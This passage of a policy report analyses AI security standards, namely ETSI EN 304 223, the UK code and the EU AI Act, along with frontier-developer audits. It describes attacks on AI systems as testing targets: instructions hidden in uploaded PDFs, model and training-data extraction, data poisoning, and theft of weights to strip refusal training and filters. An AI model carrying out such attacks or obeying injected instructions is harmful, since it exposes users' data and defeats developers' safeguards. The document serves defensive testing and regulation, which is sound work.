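The standard began as British government advice. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA published guidelines for developing AI securely, which 18 countries endorsed. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) used the guidelines to draft a voluntary code, which it published for comment in May 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that it received 123 responses, and that 80% of those who answered the question supported its plan to publish a code and then turn it into a global standard. DSIT published the final code in January 2025 and took it to ETSI.

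ETSI issued the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It has 72 provisions under 13 principles (ETSI, 2025). ETSI consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries to upgrade it to a full European standard (ETSI, *A world first*, 2026). It adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

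The standard did not become law when it was adopted. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation.

### Who has to do what

The standard divides most of its duties among three roles. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. System operators build one into their business or keep it running. Data custodians control who may use the data and how. One company can have several roles. The insurer in the earlier examples is an operator if it buys its assistant, and also a developer if it fine-tunes the model on old claims. It is probably the custodian of its customers' files in either case.

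Each provision uses "shall" for a requirement or "should" for a recommendation. The standard is voluntary, but a company that claims to follow it has to meet every requirement that applies to it.

| Activity | Who | "Shall" | "Should" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training (Principle 1) | Developers, operators, custodians | Include AI security in staff training and fit it to each person's role | Send updates through several channels |
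| Threats and risks (Principle 3) | Developers, operators | Analyse threats and manage risks, including those from new settings | Review regularly; cover AI-specific attacks |
| Testing before release (Principle 9) | Developers | Test every released model, application and system as part of a security assessment | Use independent testers; share findings; check what outputs reveal |
| Testing before deployment (Principle 9) | Operators, with developers' support | Test the system | Use independent testers |
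| Choosing a released model (Principle 7) | Developers, operators | Re-run evaluations on models they intend to use | |
| Major updates (Principle 11) | Developers | Provide security updates where possible | Test again, as for a new model |

Principle 2 requires data custodians to make sure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data, but they have no duty to test. Principle 4 recommends that developers verify that they have built in the controls the custodian specified.

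### How training and risk analysis lead to a test

Training affects the list of threats, because a product manager who has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to include it. The list then determines the tests. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which gives examples for each provision, advises developers to "scope testing based on the threats identified in threat models". One example is a chatbot that accepts PDF files. If the threat analysis shows that an attacker could hide instructions in a PDF, the testers upload such files and check whether the chatbot follows the instructions. For a system that detects fraudulent payments, the testers instead try to disguise fraud as normal spending.

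Test results are also useful for the next risk assessment, but the standard only recommends that developers share them. It does require a developer that cannot resolve a threat to tell operators, who must then tell their users. If tests show that injection works in 5% of attempts, the developer may therefore have to disclose the threat but can arguably withhold the success rate. An operator that wants a success rate for its risk assessment would then have to run its own test.

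Another weakness of the sequence is that Principle 3 requires a threat analysis but only recommends that it cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. A company that lists only stolen passwords and unpatched servers, and then tests only for those, has arguably complied with Principles 3 and 9. Principle 2 requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", and an auditor could object on that basis. But no known chat assistant withstands all such attacks, and Principle 3 states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls, so the auditor would have to decide how much resistance is enough.

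A company can meet the separate testing requirement in Principle 9 by giving its existing testers a wider scope, provided they have the skills. For the chatbot, ETSI's guide suggests expanding the annual penetration test to include the AI threats from the threat analysis, and also checking for ordinary application flaws. Such a test of Lilli would have covered its unprotected endpoints as well as its model. DSIT took the same approach to training, and said it was not proposing a separate regime for AI. Extending existing tests in this way answers much of the objection that AI security needs no second framework.

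### What the standard leaves optional

Principle 9 requires a test without specifying what counts as one. The standard defines "risk assessment" and "threat modelling" but not "security testing" or "security assessment". A developer could have its own engineers try 50 old attack prompts on a recent model and release the model after it refuses them all. CAISI's experiment showed that new attacks can work far more often than old ones, so such a test could miss most of the problem.

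The 2024 draft was more detailed and recommended red teaming or other adversarial testing of the whole system by skilled testers, if possible from outside the organisation. Some respondents found this too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming, so DSIT cut back the testing provisions. Principle 9 no longer mentions red teaming, but it still recommends independent testers with relevant skills.

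The draft addressed Principle 9 primarily to developers, but the final standard also requires operators to test before deployment. This stricter requirement is valuable because a developer testing a general-purpose assistant cannot know which databases each customer will connect to it.

Making independent testers optional is reasonable for a shop whose chatbot gives out opening hours, but harder to defend for a developer that sells one model to thousands of companies, most of which will rely on the developer's tests. The standard could have required independence only above a certain level of risk, but it does not define risk levels.

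The standard also recommends, but does not require, that developers check whether outputs let customers reverse-engineer non-public parts of the model or its training data. Carlini and colleagues copied a model's last layer this way, and Nasr and colleagues extracted people's phone numbers. A developer that offers customers an interface must protect it against attacks, for example with rate limits, but these mostly make extraction slower and more expensive. No developer could guarantee that a large model will never reproduce its training data, which would be a good reason not to require that the check find nothing. But developers could still run the check, so the standard could realistically have required it, at least for models trained on confidential records.

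The rules on updates are harder to interpret. Testing again after a major update is only recommended, but a developer has to test every model it releases, and anyone who intends to use a released model has to re-run evaluations on it. These requirements probably apply when a provider launches a new version under a new name. They leave a gap for changes that customers may not notice, such as a new filter or a retrained model at the same web address. The provider decides whether such a change is "major" and may skip the test even if it is, which would leave an operator with results only for the old system.

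The standard recommends that developers offer previews and versioned interfaces, which let customers stay on one version until they are ready to move. An operator can then repeat its most important tests before each move.

### A small firm buys a chat assistant

New York's rule does not require the ten-person insurance broker from the previous section to test its assistant. The European standard has no exemption for small firms, so the broker would have to test if it chose to follow the standard. Suppose the broker buys a finished assistant from a software vendor, which built it on a large AI company's model. The broker is the system operator, the vendor is the developer of the system, and the AI company is the developer of the model.

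The broker can do a useful test without specialists, but should first check the assistant's permissions, since Principle 2 allows an assistant only the access it needs to do its job. If the assistant's account can open every file, restricting that access will probably do more good than testing another hundred prompts. An employee can then spend a day on the same test as the insurer's, trying to get a fictitious customer's file in as many different ways as possible. If the assistant accepts documents, the employee also uploads one with hidden instructions to list other customers. For an independent check, the broker could hire a penetration tester and include OWASP's list of risks for language models in the scope, as ETSI's guide suggests for chatbots.

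For much of the rest, the broker depends on the vendor, and through it on the AI company.

| What the broker should ask for | Does the standard require the developer to provide it? |
| --- | --- |
| How it uses and stores customers' data, and who can see it | Yes |
| Threats it could not resolve | Yes |
| Guidance on configuring the assistant | Yes |
| Notice of security updates | Yes |
| Help with testing before launch | Arguably; operators have to test "with support from Developers" |
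| The findings of its own tests | No, only recommended |
| Where the training data came from | No; it has to keep records for public data, but sharing them is only recommended |
| Advance access to new versions | No, only recommended |

Without the test findings, the broker could have difficulty complying with Principle 7, which requires it to re-run evaluations on the model it intends to use. It cannot repeat tests it has never seen, so it would have to write its own or run a free scanner such as garak, if its contract allows this.

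A ten-person firm also has little power to make a large supplier answer its questions. Hall, in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, written for DSIT, suggests that customers refer to the standard in procurement and supplier requirements. This could help if enough customers do it, because a vendor could then prepare one set of answers for everyone. In a survey of 350 UK businesses that used or were considering AI, which DSIT cited in 2024, 39% said there were no specific security features they expected AI companies to build in and another 33% were unsure, so vendors may have had few questions to answer.

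Even with full cooperation, the broker could not establish whether the training data had been poisoned or whether an intruder was copying prompts on the AI company's servers. It could read the vendor's test report but not easily confirm that the tests were sound. If it bought the assistant through a reseller, it might have even less information, because the standard has no role for companies that only resell AI.

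If the vendor will not supply proper documentation, the broker can still buy the assistant under Principle 7, but it must justify the decision in writing, assess the risk, add safeguards and share the documentation with users. This rule is sensible for a small firm because the most effective safeguard may be one the firm controls completely, such as keeping medical reports out of the files the assistant can open.

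### What counts as a "process"

The survey in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), mentioned at the start, shows how hard it is to learn from general questions whether companies test their AI. The survey asked whether the respondent's organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them. In 2026, 64% said yes, up from 37% the year before.

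A company could answer yes if it sends each vendor a questionnaire, holds a meeting to discuss what could go wrong, or attacks the tool before using it. Under the standard, the questionnaire would count as due diligence under Principle 2, and the meeting would fall under Principle 3. Only attacking the tool does what Principle 9 requires. SC Media's *Security risk assessments for AI tools nearly double* reported the 64% as companies that assess risks, which is a possible reading, but the question does not distinguish between the three activities. The periodic reviews that 40% reported are not necessarily more thorough than a single review, since a company can send out the same questionnaire every year.

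The sample is another reason for caution. According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the 804 respondents from 92 countries were senior executives, academics, and cybersecurity leaders from civil society and the public sector. They are probably more interested in security than the average manager, and some may not know exactly what their staff do before launching a chatbot. The rise of 27 percentage points is too large to dismiss, but a change in the mix of respondents could explain part of it.

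In the UK survey of 350 businesses, which used a question similar to the Forum's, 47% had no cybersecurity practices specifically for AI, 13% were unsure, and the remaining 40% had some. The Forum's result for 2025 was similar. A more informative survey would ask whether anyone had tried to make the tool break its security rules before launch, how many attempts they made, and what they found.

### Objections about cost and vagueness

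techUK (2024), a trade association for the technology industry, reported that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new UK code. They wanted the government to apply existing standards to AI first and then look for gaps. DSIT pointed to the 80% support for its plan, but that figure counts each response once, even one from a trade association that speaks for many companies. The better reply is that the standard itself directs companies, in several places, to build on their existing training and software processes.

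Cost was a more common worry. Of the 65 organisations that answered DSIT's question about it, 62% expected financial or other effects from following the code, 15% expected none and 23% did not know. Very few gave figures. DSIT acknowledged the costs but said it believed the impact of a successful attack would outweigh them.

That comparison leaves out how likely an attack is and how much the code would reduce that likelihood. If following the code costs a firm £15,000 a year and a breach would cost £500,000, compliance is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by more than three percentage points (15,000 ÷ 500,000). It might do so for the broker with sensitive files, but almost certainly would not for the shop with the opening-hours chatbot. ETSI says that the standard lowers compliance costs, which is plausible for a multinational that must satisfy several countries'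 rules but not for a small firm that had none to follow before.

techUK also warned of a significant shortage of people with the skills to check AI systems, so even a firm that can afford a test may not get a good one. DSIT replied that a study it had commissioned of the UK market found a significant number of companies offering AI security services that match parts of the code. This shows that a firm can find someone to hire, but not that there are enough good testers for every firm that would need one.

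The complaint about vagueness has been harder to answer. When DSIT asked whether the draft had enough detail, 45% of respondents said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. DSIT called the 45% a majority, although it was less than half. Even among those who said yes and explained their answer, the most common request was for more detail. The IET, a professional body for engineers, asked whether the end user of a self-driving vehicle would be the driver or the operator. DSIT revised the definitions and made clear that one organisation can have several roles, but a company with an unusual product may still have to work out which roles it has.

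DSIT responded mainly by commissioning an implementation guide, which became the basis of ETSI's. It chose not to add this detail to the code as sub-provisions, because it did not want the code to be prescriptive and because the existing level of detail had support. The guide helps companies that do not know where to start, but its examples are optional, and those for Principle 9 do not set a minimum number of attempts or a success rate that would count as a failure. It also does not explain how to verify that a company has met each provision.

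Another ETSI document, TS 104 216, covers conformance assessment. EN 304 223 already refers readers to it for guidance on evaluating AI systems, but a WiredGov notice in January 2026 described TS 104 216 as still in development. ETSI's May 2026 article on the standard mentioned the implementation guide and comparisons with other countries' rules, but not TS 104 216.

Hall's description of the standard's requirements as "clear, testable" fits some of them, such as publishing a cryptographic hash for each model component a developer shares, but it fits the requirement for a security test much less well. Without agreed criteria, one assessor could accept the developer's 50 old prompts as a test while another rejects them for not addressing the threats the developer had identified. TS 104 216 could settle many such disputes by requiring testers to record which threats they tested, how many attempts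 and techniques they used, and which version of the system they attacked.

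## The EU AI Act and outside audits of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act is binding law, whereas EN 304 223 is voluntary. The Act sets security rules for companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for those that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

### Training, risk management and security for high-risk systems

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would need were not ready. The table shows the position in December 2026.

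| Article | Who must comply | What they must do | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, AI literacy | Companies that provide AI systems or use them | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 9, risk management | Providers of high-risk systems | Identify, estimate and reduce risks; test the system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
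| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Providers of high-risk systems | Make the system accurate, reliable and resistant to attack | Same as Article 9 |
| 55, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Evaluate the model, manage systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model | 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

Article 4 originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now only have to support its development, and need not guarantee that any particular employee reaches a given level. AI literacy also covers much more than security, so a company could probably comply by teaching staff when to distrust a chatbot's answers, without covering prompt injection.

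Article 9 contains the Act's risk assessment requirements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. This is close to NIST's definition. The current wording in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate the risks from foreseeable misuse, consider what it learns after launch, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

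Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Article 15* also lists attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err) and confidentiality attacks. A recital, one of the Act's explanatory notes, covers vulnerabilities in the computers and networks on which the AI runs, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An ordinary software flaw like the SQL injection in Lilli would therefore be relevant to a high-risk system.

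Articles 9 and 15 probably would not apply to the insurer's chat assistant. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but answering questions about claims is a different use.

### Whether Article 15 requires a test

Read alone, Article 15 requires the system to be secure but does not require anyone to attack it and record what happens. A provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but has no similar duty to state an attack success rate.

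Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market. The tests must ensure that the system meets all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 15, so design documents alone are not enough. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist from a German research institute, likewise treats recorded test reports as evidence of compliance.

The Act thus requires a form of vulnerability assessment but makes it part of risk management, whereas EN 304 223 has a separate principle for it. This could affect what gets tested. If a rival copies a vendor's CV-screening model through its public interface, the theft hurts the vendor but may not threaten anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. A risk team working only from Article 9's list of harms could therefore leave out this kind of attack. Testers should include it because Article 15 mentions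 confidentiality attacks.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both of those requirements as resilience against disruptions to performance. That interpretation fits poisoning and adversarial examples better than leaks. A CV-screening model could rank every candidate correctly while revealing another applicant's address, and a tester who measured only its performance would miss the leak.

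Article 9 is more exact than EN 304 223 in that it requires testers to use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose. For example, the CV vendor could require that hidden text praising a candidate raise the score in fewer than 1% of attempts. As with the insurer's test, about 300 varied attempts without a success would support that claim with 95% confidence.

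However, the vendor chooses both the threshold and the attacks. It could set the threshold at 20% and argue that this was appropriate because a recruiter reads every CV anyway. An outside assessor might object, but the vendor does not need one. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently require outside assessment.

Some companies can reuse an ordinary security assessment. Many AI systems fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital components. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The July amendments repeat this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. The rule avoids duplicate paperwork, which was the main objection to a second framework. But the amending regulation explains that the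 rule applies only to requirements covered by the product's declaration of conformity, so a manufacturer that had checked only passwords and updates should not be treated as having shown that its system resists data poisoning.

Older systems may be exempt from the requirements for years. If a vendor launches its CV software in November 2027, a month before the rules start, it can keep selling the software without complying until it significantly changes the design. If researchers find a new way to manipulate the software in 2029, Article 15 still would not apply, because their discovery does not change the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

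### Separate duties for the most capable models

Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives their developers four duties:

- Evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, to identify and reduce systemic risks.
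- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- Track serious incidents and report them to the authorities.
- Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The July amendments did not postpone these duties, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out.

The "adversarial testing" in the first duty examines what people could make the model do, not the developer's own security. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares three such tests for the risk that a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model code in which the testers have planted a flaw. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions, and CyberGym uses a larger and more varied set of flaws but appears to cost the most. A developer could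 learn a great deal about the model's hacking ability from all three tests without learning whether an intruder could copy the model from its servers.

The fourth duty covers that danger but does not specify how a developer should establish that its protection is adequate. Article 55 has no equivalent of Article 9's rule that tests must check compliance with the security requirements. It also covers the model and its infrastructure without mentioning customers' prompts, which the intruders at Dragos's three inference providers copied. Data protection law applies to prompts that contain personal information, but a prompt describing a company's confidential plans may contain none.

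### Theft removes safeguards

Developers filter prompts and answers, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, and train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The filters and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't restrict a thief who runs a copy of the weights elsewhere. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the thief can weaken it by training the model further. People have extracted only part of a commercial model's weights by querying it, whereas someone who broke into the developer's systems could copy all of them.

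A risk assessment that counts on those safeguards therefore also depends on the weights staying secret. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives useful help with a dangerous task in 60% of attempts without safeguards and in 1% with them. (These numbers are invented.) Suppose also that a criminal group has a 10% chance of stealing the weights this year, and will use the public service if it fails. The average success rate it can expect is:

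> 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%

Better filters that cut the 1% to 0.5% would lower the total only to 6.45%, while better server security that cut the chance of theft to 5% would lower it to 3.95%. A test of the filters therefore covers the smaller part of the problem for this group.

The calculation would be different for the public as a whole. Millions of people can try to get around the filters, while few groups could break into a major developer, so the filters may prevent more harm. But a developer can repair a filter the day after somebody gets past it, whereas it cannot recall a stolen copy of the model. A developer therefore needs evidence about both its filters and its protection against theft, from people who may have different skills.

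### What the Code of Practice adds

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how a developer can comply. The Code is voluntary, but developers that do not follow it must show the Commission that they have met Article 55 some other way. Following the Code helps demonstrate compliance but does not create a legal presumption of it.

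Developers that sign the Safety and Security chapter must keep the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft at an acceptable level throughout the model's life. They first decide which attackers, including employees, they need to withstand. The chapter lists protective measures such as keeping a register of everywhere the weights are stored, encrypting the weights, and limiting the people and programs that can reach them. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, draws attention to the requirements on physical security and insider threats, which include background checks on staff who could access the weights. Banks and defence companies have taken similar precautions for decades, so a good conventional security team could assess most of these measures.

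The chapter also covers unreleased models, which the Act may or may not cover. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* calls for protection throughout a model's entire life, "if appropriate". A thief might well prefer an unreleased model, because it is likely to be the developer's best.

A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for misuse, since a criminal gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one, but it makes less sense for confidentiality, because the exempt model's weights may contain private training data that the free model's weights do not.

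The Code treats outside checks of a developer's security separately from outside checks of its model's behaviour. Its section on security assurance includes independent security reviews and red teaming, though a developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The rules on model evaluations also call for independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer is exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code. The second exemption would be a poor reason to skip a security review, because two models can behave alike even if one is stored on much better protected servers.

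### What outside auditors can assess today

The Act's recitals leave developers some choice about who does the adversarial testing. The European Commission's *Recital 114* refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger role for outsiders, in which independent auditors would use confidential information to verify what leading developers claim about safety and security. The audits would cover the theft of both user data and models, and would include models that a company uses only internally.

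Brundage and colleagues consider conventional security audits mature but assessments of weight protection and adversarial robustness far less developed. An auditor can use established methods to check whether a developer promptly removes former employees' accounts. Determining whether the weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service is much harder, because the auditor would have to imitate an attacker with years to work and perhaps help from an employee.

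They divide audits into four assurance levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They recommend it for frontier developers in general. Level 2 gives the auditor more access and relies less on the company's statements, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. An organisation that relies on a developer's audit report today should therefore assume that the auditor could have missed something the developer hid.

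For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society about what the field should work on first, then refined the results at a workshop. Participants scored possible projects separately for importance and cost-effectiveness. Protocols for assessing and auditing the security of AI companies and systems came seventh in importance. The argument for them is that AI systems have become valuable targets for theft and poisoning, while companies and governments still lack systematic ways of protecting them. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage came first, and special hardware that protects weights while the model runs came fourth.

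Without an audit, a developer may have little evidence that its protections work, though it makes some sense to rank an audit below those protections because it does not stop a thief by itself. There is also no consensus on what assessors should test, which may be why specifications for top-tier red teaming came second in cost-effectiveness. One assessor might try to break in from the internet, while another starts with an engineer's account and tries to copy the weights. A developer could easily pass the first test and fail the second, and customers told only that it had "passed a security assessment" would not know which test it took.

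Three of the paper's authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. Two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses all this and acknowledges that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the other authors, gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias in the method.

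The disclosure is unusually thorough, and a vendor would be unlikely to arrange a seventh-place result. The review is only a partial remedy, because reviewers can check whether the conclusions follow from the interviews but not how participants would have answered different questions. With just over 20 participants, the exact order also means little. The ranking is decent evidence that experts consider audits important, but much weaker evidence that audits deserve more money than the project in eighth place.

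### Audits as a formality

Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier audits could become a "checkbox exercise". The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. If the criteria are also vague, an auditor can approve weak protection without breaking any rule. This risk is particularly high for weight protection and adversarial robustness, where the methods are least settled.

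They propose that auditors disclose financial ties, choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and working for a developer. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A new body would supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for auditors of US listed companies. These proposals are sensible, but a supervisor can't enforce a standard that nobody has written. Until a standard exists, a report that lists the attacks tried, the auditors' access and the test date is more useful than a certificate.

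The date matters because developers change their systems constantly, and an accurate finding may become misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a finding that only 40 people can access the weights would lapse when the developer copied the weights to a new data centre.

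### Audits as a source of leaks

Auditors may need to see model internals, training methods and security records, and each person who sees them is another possible route for a leak. The finished report would also be a useful guide for a thief. Suppose an audit finds flaws whose repair halves the yearly chance of theft, but the auditors' access adds one percentage point. The audit would then lower the risk from 10% to 6% for one developer, but raise it from 1% to 1.5% for another that was more secure to begin with. These numbers are also invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The objection is therefore stronger for a developer that is already very secure, though it may be hard to know which developers those are without an audit.

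Careful design can reduce the added risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few of the auditors, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. The public would get a redacted report, while the board and in some cases regulators would get the full one. To test weight protection without using real weights, the developer could put a large file of random numbers in the same storage, under the same protection, and ask the testers to steal it.

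EU law also limits how much a regulator can demand. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity, explain that a required evaluation must be suitable, necessary and balanced. If two evaluations are equally effective, the regulator should choose the less burdensome one, and access to sensitive parts of the model counts as a burden. They suggest starting with less demanding tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are worrying or unclear.

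This works well for measuring what a model can do, because a model that fails an easy hacking task will probably fail a realistic one. It works less well for security. If a junior tester spends a day trying to steal the file of random numbers and fails, the developer learns very little about what an intelligence service could do in a year.
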